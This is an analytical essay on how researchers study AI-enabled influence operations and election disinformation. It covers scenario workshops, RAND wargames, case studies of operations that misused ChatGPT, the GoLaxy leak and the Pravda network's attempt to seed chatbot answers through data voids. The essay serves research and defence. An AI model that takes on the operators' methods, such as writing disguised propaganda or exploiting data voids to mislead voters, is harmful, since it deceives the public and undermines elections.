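Seger's article *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026) retells the bank run and argues that every step has a basis in real conditions and precedents. The table pairs each step with the nearest real event. Northern Rock, in the sixth row, was a British bank whose savers queued to withdraw their money in September 2007 after news that the Bank of England was giving it emergency support.

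| Step in the scenario | Nearest real event or condition | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile states wear down confidence in UK banks with exaggerated reports and troll accounts | Persistent foreign information operations against the UK | Partly: the operations have many targets besides banks |
| Small but real thefts from accounts come to light, and hostile accounts present them as a cover-up | Cyberattacks and IT failures at UK banks | Partly: the failures hurt confidence without a cover-up story |
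| Panic spreads through messaging apps | Metro Bank rumours, 2019 | Well, on a small scale |
| Deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic | Fake videos of the money-saving expert Martin Lewis | Partly: fraudsters wanted investments, and one victim put in £76,000 |
| Banking apps fail under the surge of withdrawals | Earlier outages at UK banks | Partly: the outages had other causes |
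| Emergency support for one bank convinces people that it is collapsing | Northern Rock, 2007 | Well, but without a hostile campaign |
| The whole financial system heads for collapse | No case caused by disinformation | No precedent |

Metro Bank is the best precedent for the role of rumour. The bank discovered an accounting error in January 2019, and by May its shares had fallen 70 per cent, according to Which?'s *Metro Bank share price plummets* (2019). The rumours that followed had some truth behind them. WhatsApp messages claimed that the bank was trying to seize the contents of customers' safety deposit boxes, and told customers to empty the boxes and withdraw their money. The Independent's *Metro Bank says customers’ money safe after WhatsApp rumour sparks panic* described hundreds of people queuing outside branches in west London, and photographs of the queues on Twitter spread the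 panic further. On a systems map this would be a loop, because the rumour produced queues that made it more believable.

The episode was also small. The Financial Times' *Metro panic shows need for more proactive regulation* (2019) described "a few dozen customers" emptying their boxes and called the comparison with Northern Rock irresponsible. Even 500 people queuing would have been only about 0.03 per cent of Metro Bank's 1.7 million customers. The rumour spread without AI and apparently without the involvement of a hostile state.

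Seger says the full scenario hasn't happened because the right combination of factors has not yet come together. That may be true, but the same could be said of any scenario that hasn't happened. Alternatively, one step in the scenario may be weak. In 2019 a statutory scheme guaranteed the first £85,000 of each customer's savings, much more than in 2007, so most people had little reason to rush to withdraw their money. The guarantee did not cover safety deposit boxes, which may be why the rumour featured them. A workshop could test its scenario by asking a specialist in deposit insurance at what point the panic would stop.

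### The claim to have anticipated COVID-19 and Southport

Seger also writes that similar exercises by the same authors anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics like those of the 2024 Southport riots. If this claim held up, it would be a strong argument for the method, because scenario exercises rarely have a record of success.

The Cambridge report alone can't show that the workshops anticipated COVID-19. Seger and colleagues published it on 14 October 2020, seven months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and CSER introduced it with examples of false cures and rumours about the virus already circulating. The workshops may well have taken place earlier. *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), a post about the Demos study in the newsletter distillations/constellations, reports that the study dates the earlier scenario work to 2018. One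 of the scenarios was a pandemic with speculation about its origin, widespread disinformation and extra pressure on health services. This is presumably the "global health crisis", the first of the six Cambridge scenarios. If the participants wrote it down in that form in 2018, they anticipated a good deal of what happened with COVID-19.

How much credit they deserve depends on how surprising the scenario was. Pandemic influenza had been near the top of the UK's national risk register since 2008, and rumours about origins and cures had accompanied earlier epidemics, including Ebola in West Africa. People asked to combine a health crisis with disinformation would very likely have come up with this scenario. They would have deserved more credit for foreseeing something less obvious, such as governments losing trust by reversing their advice on face masks.

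The report appeared almost four years before the Southport riots, but its scenarios resemble them only loosely. The closest of the six, "xenophobic ethnic cleansing", is far graver than a week of riots. According to Seger, the trouble began when officials were slow to release facts about a violent attack and false stories about the attacker's identity spread instead. *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies* groups its threats under four themes: adversaries can interfere more easily, abundant information spreads attention thin, insular communities reject unwelcome facts, and new technology makes sources harder to judge. These themes fit much of what happened online that summer, but they don't include official silence, the part that a government could most easily have changed.

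The remaining scenarios were character assassination, a state fake news campaign, economic collapse and a general loss of the ability to tell truth from fiction. Anyone who picks the best two matches out of six afterwards, with no rule for what counts as a match, will usually find some successes. The pandemic scenario suggests that the participants had a good sense of what could go wrong, but it is not enough to show that the method predicts crises better than an informed guess.

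### RAND's Societal Warfare games

RAND, where Herman Kahn wrote his nuclear scenarios, has long run crisis games under the label "The Day After". It used them to study nuclear proliferation before turning to information warfare in the 1990s. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a game in which senior national security figures and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an information-warfare crisis during a regional military conflict.

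The current series applies the format to artificial general intelligence. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) draws on seven two-hour games run between June 2025 and April 2026. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that considers national security questions for the president. In this format, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

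In the Societal Warfare scenario, China runs a coordinated information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their fears about AI's safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Notetakers recorded each discussion on a standard template, and the researchers looked for themes that recurred across the games.

The players found it hard to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart, and struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time for a decision to be useful. They also saw gaps between the federal government and the states, since state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. The players thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate against such a fast campaign,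 and that the United States and its allies lacked the means to attribute and respond to it together.

RAND reports that the hostile narratives succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the narratives were especially convincing. But nobody in the game played the public. The designers wrote the scenario so that the narratives would succeed, and the explanation for their success is the players' opinion. It may well be right, but showing that would take surveys or experiments with real audiences. The attribution finding has firmer support, because the players had to decide on attribution themselves and found it difficult. Support for the federal-state finding is weaker than that but stronger than for the trust finding. Because the game had only federal roles, it can show that the committee doesn't know whom to call in a state government, but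 not what the governor would have done.

The designers also fixed the attack in advance, which limits what the game can say about the real China. Let $C$ be the claim that China is preparing such a campaign, and $G$ the way the players behave. They would have behaved the same way whether or not the claim is true, so

$$P(G \mid C) = P(G \mid \text{not } C)$$

and by Bayes' theorem the probability of $C$ is the same after the game as before it. Running seven hundred games would make no difference. The result is conditional: if this attack came, the response would probably stall at these points. This is still worth knowing, in the same way that a school can learn from a fire drill that an exit is locked without knowing how likely a fire is. In terms of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, the game fills in the scenario $s_i$ and may help with the damage $x_i$, but it adds nothing to the probability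 $p_i$.

Attribution has one indirect connection with likelihood, since an adversary has more reason to try a campaign like this if it knows the United States can't attribute it in time. To explore this, RAND would need players on the Chinese side free to choose whether and how to attack. Even then, the game would mostly record what American players think Chinese officials would do.

### Scenarios by the public and by GPT-4

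Before 2025, a few researchers had tried to extend scenario writing beyond small groups of professionals. One reason was that experts' expectations of a technology often lean towards what they want it to do, as Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) note in their review of earlier work in *Simulating Policy Impacts*. In 2023, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger used scenarios written by laypeople to map the harms that generative AI might do in the news environment. They grouped 50 types of harm under 10 themes, including media quality, politics and social cohesion.

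In early 2024 Barnett and colleagues used GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, to write scenarios. At first they named only a theme and asked for ten scenarios on each. The scenarios repeated the same few ideas. For well-being, nine in ten discussed mental harm and none mentioned physical harm. The researchers then named each of the 50 types of harm and asked for three short stories about it, set in the United States in 2029. They also had the model rewrite every story as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act were in force. This article sets transparency rules, such as labels on deepfakes. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm, and the team dropped 33 of the 150 pairs of original and rewritten stories.

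The 117 remaining pairs went to 234 people, who rated the stories for severity, plausibility, the magnitude of the harm and how much of it fell on vulnerable groups. They found most of the stories plausible. They thought the transparency rules would reduce harms to labour and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security, the two areas most relevant to the election question.

These ratings measure how people respond to a story about a law. GPT-4 generated each rewrite, including whether companies obeyed the rules and whether the labels worked, and no opponent was trying to get around them. Raters who saw both versions of a story could probably also guess the purpose of the comparison.

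An analyst today can learn more from the failed first attempt. Somebody who asks a model for "risks to elections" may get ten versions of the same deepfake scenario and mistake them for an overview of the subject. Models are much better now, so the skew may be smaller, but an analyst can easily check by repeating the request and counting the distinct harms. A model could also help a workshop that has settled on its story too early, by producing fifty variations for the experts to keep or reject.

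### Who takes part and how far the results repeat

People in groups settle on early ideas too, particularly when a senior person speaks first. *Unsecurities Lab participant report* (Jones, 2026) describes a workshop in which government practitioners and academics watched a film featuring AI-generated biology and discussed the threats they saw in it. How they interpreted an ambiguous threat depended on their professional background, which ranged from evolutionary biology to crisis response. The participants sat at three tables, and the organisers noted which observations came up independently at all three. Other workshops could easily copy this. If three groups mapped the same bank run without seeing one another's work, a failure point on all three maps would deserve more attention than one on a single map.

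The choice of players also affects what gets recorded as a gap. RAND's games included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. If a law student doesn't know which agency warns a governor, the notetaker may wrongly record that no agency is responsible. Former officials can hide a real gap by relying on a procedure that no longer exists. RAND could catch both errors by showing its list of gaps to current officials.

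Most of these exercises leave out ordinary people, even though their reactions drive the crisis. The Demos bank run depends on how frightened savers become, which experts decided. A similar British study from July 2026, supported by Crest Advisory (2026), drew on published evidence, 12 expert interviews and two expert roundtables to model a natural disaster, a security crisis and a constitutional or political crisis. To find out whether people would believe a rumour, an organiser could show it to a few hundred members of the public and give them a full explanation afterwards.

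Repeating a game helps show whether a difficulty was specific to one group of players. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that RAND ran the Societal Warfare game seven times and a related one four times. RAND also held 17 games in Europe, or with European scenarios, between October 2025 and February 2026. A weakness that appeared in both the United States and Europe would be less likely to come from the habits of people in Washington.

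Repeating a game is most useful when the organisers count what the players do. In *The Coming Storm*, a study of escalation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), 29 per cent of the teams playing the United States and NATO began by increasing weapons transfers to Ukraine, and 20 per cent by strengthening air and missile defence. The researchers could then compare choices before and after a crisis. For Societal Warfare, the organisers could similarly count the groups that blamed China before the two hours were up. The phrase "players struggled" could describe three groups or all seven. Even if all seven failed, chance could have played a large part, because seven groups that each had a 65 per cent chance of failing would all fail about one time in twenty ($0.65^7 \approx 0.05$).

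The groups' choices are easiest to count when every group faces the same attack and has the same options. A human attacker who can improvise is more likely to find a weakness that the designers missed, but this makes each game a different test. An election authority with money for several games could let the attacker improvise in the first two, then script the most damaging attack for the rest.

### Scoring an exercise afterwards

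Nobody seems to have scored the Cambridge scenarios systematically against later events. For that, the organisers would have had to publish dated scenarios at the time and break them into checkable claims. One claim might be that, in the first 24 hours after a violent attack, a false story about the attacker's identity reaches more people than any police statement. An outsider could then check this against every such attack over the next few years, including those that were not followed by a riot.

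A systems map needs two scores: the share of actual failures that it listed, and the share of its listed points that mattered. For example, the map of the polling-station rumour might list 40 failure points. If a real rumour of this kind spreads at the next election, and an official review finds ten failures, eight of them on the map, then the map included 80 per cent of what went wrong, but only 20 per cent of its points mattered in that crisis. Organisers who reported only the first figure could improve it by adding more points to the map. The scores also need a baseline, such as a list that two experienced election officials write in an afternoon. If their list includes seven of the ten failures, the workshop hasn't added much for its cost.

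Policy games allow a quicker test because the organisers don't have to wait for a crisis. A government that creates a rapid attribution team in response to RAND's findings could run the same game with new players and measure how long they take to name a culprit. If they are faster than the original players, the team probably helps against that scripted campaign. The government would need formal expert estimates and evidence from past operations to judge how likely such a campaign is and whether real operators would run it that way.

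## Case studies of single influence operations

Most evidence of how real operators behave comes from case studies. One good case proves that a kind of operation is possible, but not that it is common. Clumsy operators are presumably easier to catch, so the known cases may not be typical.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose careless operators run half of all influence operations and careful ones run the other half. If investigators catch 60 per cent of the careless operations and 10 per cent of the careful ones, the careless share of those caught is

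$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

Someone who read every case study would conclude that six in seven operations are careless, when in fact half are, and studying each case more closely wouldn't correct the error.

### Process tracing and the choice of a case

Social scientists who study single cases often use process tracing. They list the steps that must have happened if an explanation is true, then look for evidence of each step. For example, if a contractor in China used ChatGPT to write posts for fake American accounts on X, the contractor must have got access to ChatGPT, asked for the posts and passed them to whoever ran the accounts.

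Some traces prove much more than others. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described "hoop" tests, which an explanation must pass to survive, and "smoking guns", which rarely turn up unless the explanation is true. If the contractor wrote the posts, the ChatGPT account must have been active before they appeared, so the dates are a hoop test. ChatGPT output that appears word for word on X is closer to a smoking gun. Bayes' theorem puts a size on the difference. For an explanation $H$ and a trace $E$,

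$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the analyst starts out 20 per cent sure of the explanation. The dates would fit 99 per cent of the time if the explanation is true and 60 per cent of the time if it is false. A fit raises the probability only to 29 per cent, although a mismatch would cut it to below 1 per cent. Matching text might turn up half the time if the explanation is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. Finding it would raise the probability from 20 per cent to 93 per cent.

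The lessons a researcher can draw from a case also depend on why they chose it. A typical case shows how most operations of its kind work. An extreme case, such as the largest or best-funded operation known, shows what operators can do at the limit. A critical case is one where a theory is either most or least likely to hold. For example, if operators with a strong model, plenty of money and a year of preparation still attract no audience, that is strong evidence against the theory that a strong model is enough to reach voters.

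This advice assumes that the researcher has a list of operations to choose from. But investigators mostly study the operations that someone has caught or leaked, and then have to guess whether they were typical.

### The June 2026 report on two Chinese networks

AI companies can read what operators typed into their models, evidence that outside researchers lack. Their threat reports usually cover an operation's actor, behaviour, content and impact. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) broadly follows this pattern for two clusters of banned ChatGPT accounts, though it discusses content together with behaviour and adds a heading on how the operators handled social media platforms.

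OpenAI named one cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for answers in English and Chinese. They used VPNs to hide their location because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. OpenAI thinks they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology firm that worked for provincial governments. The team had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips blaming data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. Accounts on X posted these beside links to genuine news stories about power prices. The operators also used ChatGPT for office work, such as code to automate logins, lists of usernames and reports to their superiors. In one report they discussed how to build believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts in case Facebook closed the main ones.

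The other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump and left out Xi Jinping. Their prompts used terms from Chinese public security work, and one user described the accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

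The evidence connecting the ChatGPT users to the X accounts is strong because the accounts posted text and images that OpenAI's models had generated. OpenAI used weaker evidence to connect "Tech and Tariffs" to another set of X accounts, which falsely claimed that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted anything written by ChatGPT, but they had reposted a message from the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X later suspended them for its own reasons.

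This pattern would be surprising if the two groups were unrelated, but less so if two separate clients had rented accounts from the same supplier. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a market in which operators hire freelancers and contractors, and some appear to buy fake profiles from account farms. The claim that the network also targeted OpenAI is therefore less certain than the claim that it attacked American tariffs.

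### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated the impact using the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads beyond where the operators planted it. The scale has six categories, and an operation can move up or down as its content spreads or fades. Nimmo (2020) proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* while he was head of investigations at Graphika, a social media analysis company. By 2025 he was a principal investigator at OpenAI, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

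| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | A Polish campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the starting community | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage ran hundreds of accounts on three platforms, and only its own accounts reacted |
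| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | Reuters briefly carried a false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup preparations |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters called a Syrian rescue group fake |
| Six | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democratic Party led senior officials to resign in 2016 |

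OpenAI rated the activity in its June report Category One because it found posts on one platform, little or no engagement with most of them, and no sign that large genuine accounts had picked up the claims. The rating fits "Tech and Tariffs" well but the data-centre cluster less well, since OpenAI also writes that this cluster's output appeared on multiple platforms. If so, Nimmo's definitions would put the cluster in Category Two even without any breakout. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), a separate page about the cluster, gives no rating. Outsiders can't settle which category is right because OpenAI published screenshots rather than a list of posts, though the difference hardly matters for policy here.

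Nimmo designed the scale for investigators who need to compare operations that are still running. He argued that investigators can't measure changes in opinion that quickly, but can observe whether a message has reached new people, which has to happen before it can persuade them. A high category therefore doesn't prove a large effect. For example, in May 2016 Russian operators organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which made the operation Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt.

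SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which an analyst can assess influence only as a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened otherwise. If $Y_1$ is turnout in a district with the operation and $Y_0$ is turnout without it, the effect is

$$\Delta = Y_1 - Y_0$$

Nobody observes $Y_0$, the outcome without the operation. Researchers could estimate it by comparing similar districts if the operators had targeted only some of them, but most operations post to everyone at once. The Breakout Scale avoids this problem by measuring how far an operation spreads instead of its effect on the outcome.

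The Breakout Scale also misses operations that don't need a large audience. For example, an operation that used AI agents to befriend 2,000 undecided voters in a marginal constituency through private messages could change the election result and still be Category One. In April 2025, Anthropic reported on a service that had used its model Claude to run fake political personas for paying clients. The personas built relationships and joined communities, and Anthropic said that such operations called for new measures alongside the Breakout Scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up this point and proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI.

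### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. It publishes a "sovereignty index", which it says measures how independent countries really are. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) identified the institute as the centre of a campaign promoted by ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia. The institute's index and reports tended to praise Russia and disparage Western countries.

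The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write short posts advertising the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told the model to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. OpenAI's models did not generate the articles. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that the institute had copied 34, sometimes under the wrong author's name. It credited one paper on migration to an Australian food scientist, perhaps because her name resembles that of one of the real authors. Another article calls Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The phrase suggests that someone drafted the article in a Slavic language and ran it through translation software, but it doesn't show which language.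 The ChatGPT users wrote in Russian, which is stronger evidence of a Russian origin.

OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three. Typical posts got few views, but the Telegram channels linked to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta, which investigated after a tip from OpenAI, found an even smaller audience on its own platforms. About 200 accounts followed the operation's Facebook Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts, after roughly $6,400 of advertising. That comes to at least $16 per follower, although the operators may have cared more about ad views than followers.

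Meta also found that the operation ran Instagram personas posing as analysts and journalists, with AI-generated profile photos and videos of the same non-existent people speaking to the camera. The operation had also placed fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. OpenAI does not mention the videos, and the operators may well have made them with another company's tools. An analyst who had only OpenAI's evidence would have concluded that the operators used AI for little more than publicity.

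The case is useful for judging uplift, the extra ability that an AI model gives an actor beyond what other tools provide. Anyone could have copied articles and invented an index in 2016 without AI. The model probably helped most with writing fluent posts in foreign languages, and the video generators with making videos of people who didn't exist. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* concludes that AI is speeding up foreign information operations more than transforming them. Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. The institute had listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

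The institute denies the allegations. In a statement reported by The Jerusalem Post, it said that it works in Israel, publishes original research and credits its sources in full. OpenAI said a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but the company couldn't tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They could have been partners, employees who knew nothing of the Russian side, or something in between.

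### The GoLaxy documents

The leaked files of the Beijing company GoLaxy contain much about its intentions but little about results. They came to light in April 2025, when a colleague sent a link to Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he first took the 399 pages of Chinese text for spam, then pasted parts of them into a language model to find out what they were. He brought in Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist, who was very sceptical at first.

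In the files, GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that would collect posts from Chinese and Western platforms, build profiles of individuals, and write messages suited to each of them. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the company claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and to have worked against opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 security law. In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, it also recommended messages for exploiting divisions there.

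Taiwan is the part of this case most relevant to the election question. Process tracing finds evidence of planning, but the files do not establish whether the system wrote or distributed any messages for the campaign, let alone whether voters saw them. The party that Beijing opposed won the presidency but lost its legislative majority, and former officials and experts disagree about whether the effort achieved anything. The result is very weak evidence either way because so many other things affected the election.

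Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived, Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) says that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" sophisticated AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. The dates support her reading. Most of the documents with a date are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so much of the Hong Kong work predates the language models that made the story alarming. A company also has an incentive to exaggerate its product's abilities to customers. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any election work.

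After reporters contacted GoLaxy, the company began removing references to its government work from its website. The deletions cast doubt on its claim to have no government ties. They are weak evidence about whether the system worked, because a firm with a half-finished product might have done the same to avoid American sanctions.

Ohlberg's most useful contribution is to show that GoLaxy, which looks like an extreme case from the leak alone, belongs to a large, competitive industry. Her evidence comes from procurement records, company websites and Chinese press reports. The industry grew after a 2016 directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism, and most of its customers are bodies such as hospitals, courts and local propaganda departments. Many firms sell software for managing online commenters, and people still do much of the commenting.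 For work abroad, these firms lack staff who write well in foreign languages, and a language model can fill that gap. OpenAI's data-centre cluster fits her description closely, with a private contractor, provincial clients, and prompts in Chinese for posts in English.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

The operations described so far were meant for human readers. The Pravda network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network aims mainly to influence the answers of AI chatbots. The AI Incident Database includes a finding by the French agency Viginum that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea manages the sites. The Breakout Scale has no obvious category for a chatbot that repeats a false claim to a million people one at a time, because a chatbot is neither a community nor a newspaper.

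NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 34 per cent of responses, refuted them in 48 per cent and gave no answer in 18 per cent. Voters would probably see the claims repeated less often in ordinary use, because NewsGuard's standard method puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from somebody who wants to spread it. NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

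Academic researchers who tested four chatbots later in 2025 found much lower rates. About 5 per cent of answers repeated Kremlin disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to a Kremlin-linked site. The researchers attributed these cases mainly to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot searching the web finds mostly propaganda. Their audit was small, and they called it preliminary.

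If the network has changed what models learn in training, chatbots should repeat its claims even on subjects that good newspapers cover heavily, whereas data voids should lead to mistakes mainly on obscure subjects. The Decoder reported that six of ten chatbots repeated as fact a fabricated story about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. This fits the data-void explanation better, because few English-language outlets write about Moldovan politics. The Decoder also reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but went on to cite the network's posts on the Russian platform VK, so blocking a list of websites was not enough to keep the network's material out of its answers.

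Operators can still do harm by finding data voids and filling them on purpose. A voter might ask a chatbot whether a village polling station has closed. If the only page that mentions the village is a fake one, the chatbot may well repeat it. An election authority might publish an official list of polling places for other reasons, and the list would help here too if chatbots can read it.

Newer figures don't settle how much the network matters. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time. Those claims came from controversial news in general, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 34 per cent for Pravda claims. NewsGuard also reported in 2026 that Claude had done worse on Russian claims than in May 2025, when it gave false information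 in 3 of 45 answers, none of which cited a Pravda site. Even if the answers are treated as independent, 3 failures in 45 are compatible with an underlying rate of about 1 to 18 per cent, so a modest change between two audits of this size could be due to chance.

### Testing the companies' evidence

An AI company can read the prompts that users send to its own models, but usually not those they send to other models. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* warned that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. In June OpenAI called it ironic that two Chinese operations had used an American model to attack American AI, since China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weights models that operators run locally. OpenAI did not know why these teams had done otherwise. They may have been less disciplined than other teams. If so, OpenAI's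 reports cover operators who ignore the strategy and miss those who follow it, because locally run models leave no prompts for any company to read.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI doesn't say how many suspected operations it investigated before June or why it wrote up these two, and it gives no total for the accounts or posts involved. A company may never report a dull case with no named target. It may also withhold one in which its model did serious damage, although there is no evidence that OpenAI has done so.

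OpenAI had an unusually direct stake in the June report. One set of accounts had attacked the company by name, and the other had attacked data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business and many Americans oppose for reasons of their own. E&E News' *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* predicted that the findings would strengthen claims by Republicans and others that foreigners were meddling in the debate over data centres, which was contested ahead of the midterm elections. OpenAI wrote that the operators had exploited existing public concerns and apparently hadn't shifted opinion. But readers who remember only the headline may come to suspect any neighbour who complains about an electricity bill, which a few ignored accounts on X don't justify.

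The low impact rating is harder to interpret. It is more believable because a company that wanted to exaggerate the Chinese threat would have rated the impact higher, but a low rating also suits a company whose model wrote the posts. Reporting refusals suits OpenAI too. It says ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but outsiders can't see how often similar requests succeeded.

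Independent researchers could check much of this if they had the prompts and outputs with personal details removed, the time at which the operators generated each text, and the full list of linked posts. They could then rate the operation themselves and see whether they also put it in Category One. To reduce selection bias, a company could let them draw a random sample from all the operations it had investigated in a year, including those it did not consider interesting enough to publish. Vanderbilt gave outsiders some access of this kind when it published its archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*, introduced by Goldstein and Benson, so that others could examine the evidence. Ohlberg used the files to write a different and more cautious account.

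Sharing information between companies would fill other gaps. Meta could see the followers, payments and Page histories of a Russian network aimed at Hungary's 2026 election. About 15,200 accounts followed the network's Pages, and the operators had spent around $1,400 on advertisements. They had created some Pages months ahead, filled them with legitimate news, and renamed dormant Pages all at once just before the campaign. An AI company that saw only the prompts would have missed all of this. Meta usually can't see what an operator asked a model to write, or how many drafts the operator threw away. Brandt recommends that AI companies publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies already do. An election authority could ask for more, such as an agreement that any AI company that finds an operation before a vote will send the text of the posts to the platforms and rival AI companies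 within a day.

Investigators could not use an agreement of this kind to recover prompts from a model that operators run on their own computers. In those cases, they have to work from accounts, payments, websites and sometimes a leak.

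## Counting cases across elections and incident databases

To find out whether influence operations that use AI are becoming more common, researchers have to collect and count many cases. They need an inclusion rule for choosing cases, such as "any fake video of a candidate with over 100,000 views", and a coding scheme for sorting them, perhaps by who made them and whether the makers meant to deceive. They also need a denominator to compare the count with, such as all influence operations or all elections held that year. Careful teams can make these choices differently and reach different conclusions about the same election.

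### Counts from the 2024 elections

Many people expected AI fakes to flood the 2024 elections, and several newsrooms and institutes counted cases. WIRED magazine ran one of the best-known trackers and published its rules in *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information*. The tracker accepted any image, audio or text from generative AI that involved an election or political messaging, even if no politician appeared in it. It counted a campaign aimed at several countries once for each country.

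In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) coded every case in the tracker by whether the maker meant to deceive. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that photo editors, video editors or voice actors could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

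The essay originally stated that most of the 78 uses were not deceptive, and a later correction changed this to half. "Most" would have been right if the count had excluded the four financial scams, because 39 of the remaining 74 cases, or 53 per cent, were not deceptive.

Coding cases by intent works for disinformation but misses some damage to information integrity. Kapoor and Narayanan correctly counted a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question as non-deceptive, but a voter who believes the answer may still miss the registration deadline. They had also publicly predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so a recoding by someone without a stake in that prediction would be useful. Their cost estimates apply to single items, such as one robocall in President Biden's voice. An agency that wants 10,000 different conversations with voters would save far more by using AI.

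Their strongest evidence comes from comparing AI with older methods. They cite the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, which found seven times as many "cheap fakes" as AI fakes in misinformation about the 2024 US election. Cheap fakes use ordinary editing, such as slowing down a speech so the speaker sounds drunk. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes.

The Alan Turing Institute counted only content that had gone viral. It found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to Europarabct. This rule suits a study of impact, since a video can't change votes if nobody watches it, but it also makes a small total likely.

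In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence that AI had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He gave two main reasons: AI produced little misleading content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often agreed with it already. He also described harms that a count of viral fakes leaves out. Some voters could not tell whether election material was authentic, and a real candidate received online abuse after people thought the candidacy was fake because the profile picture looked edited.

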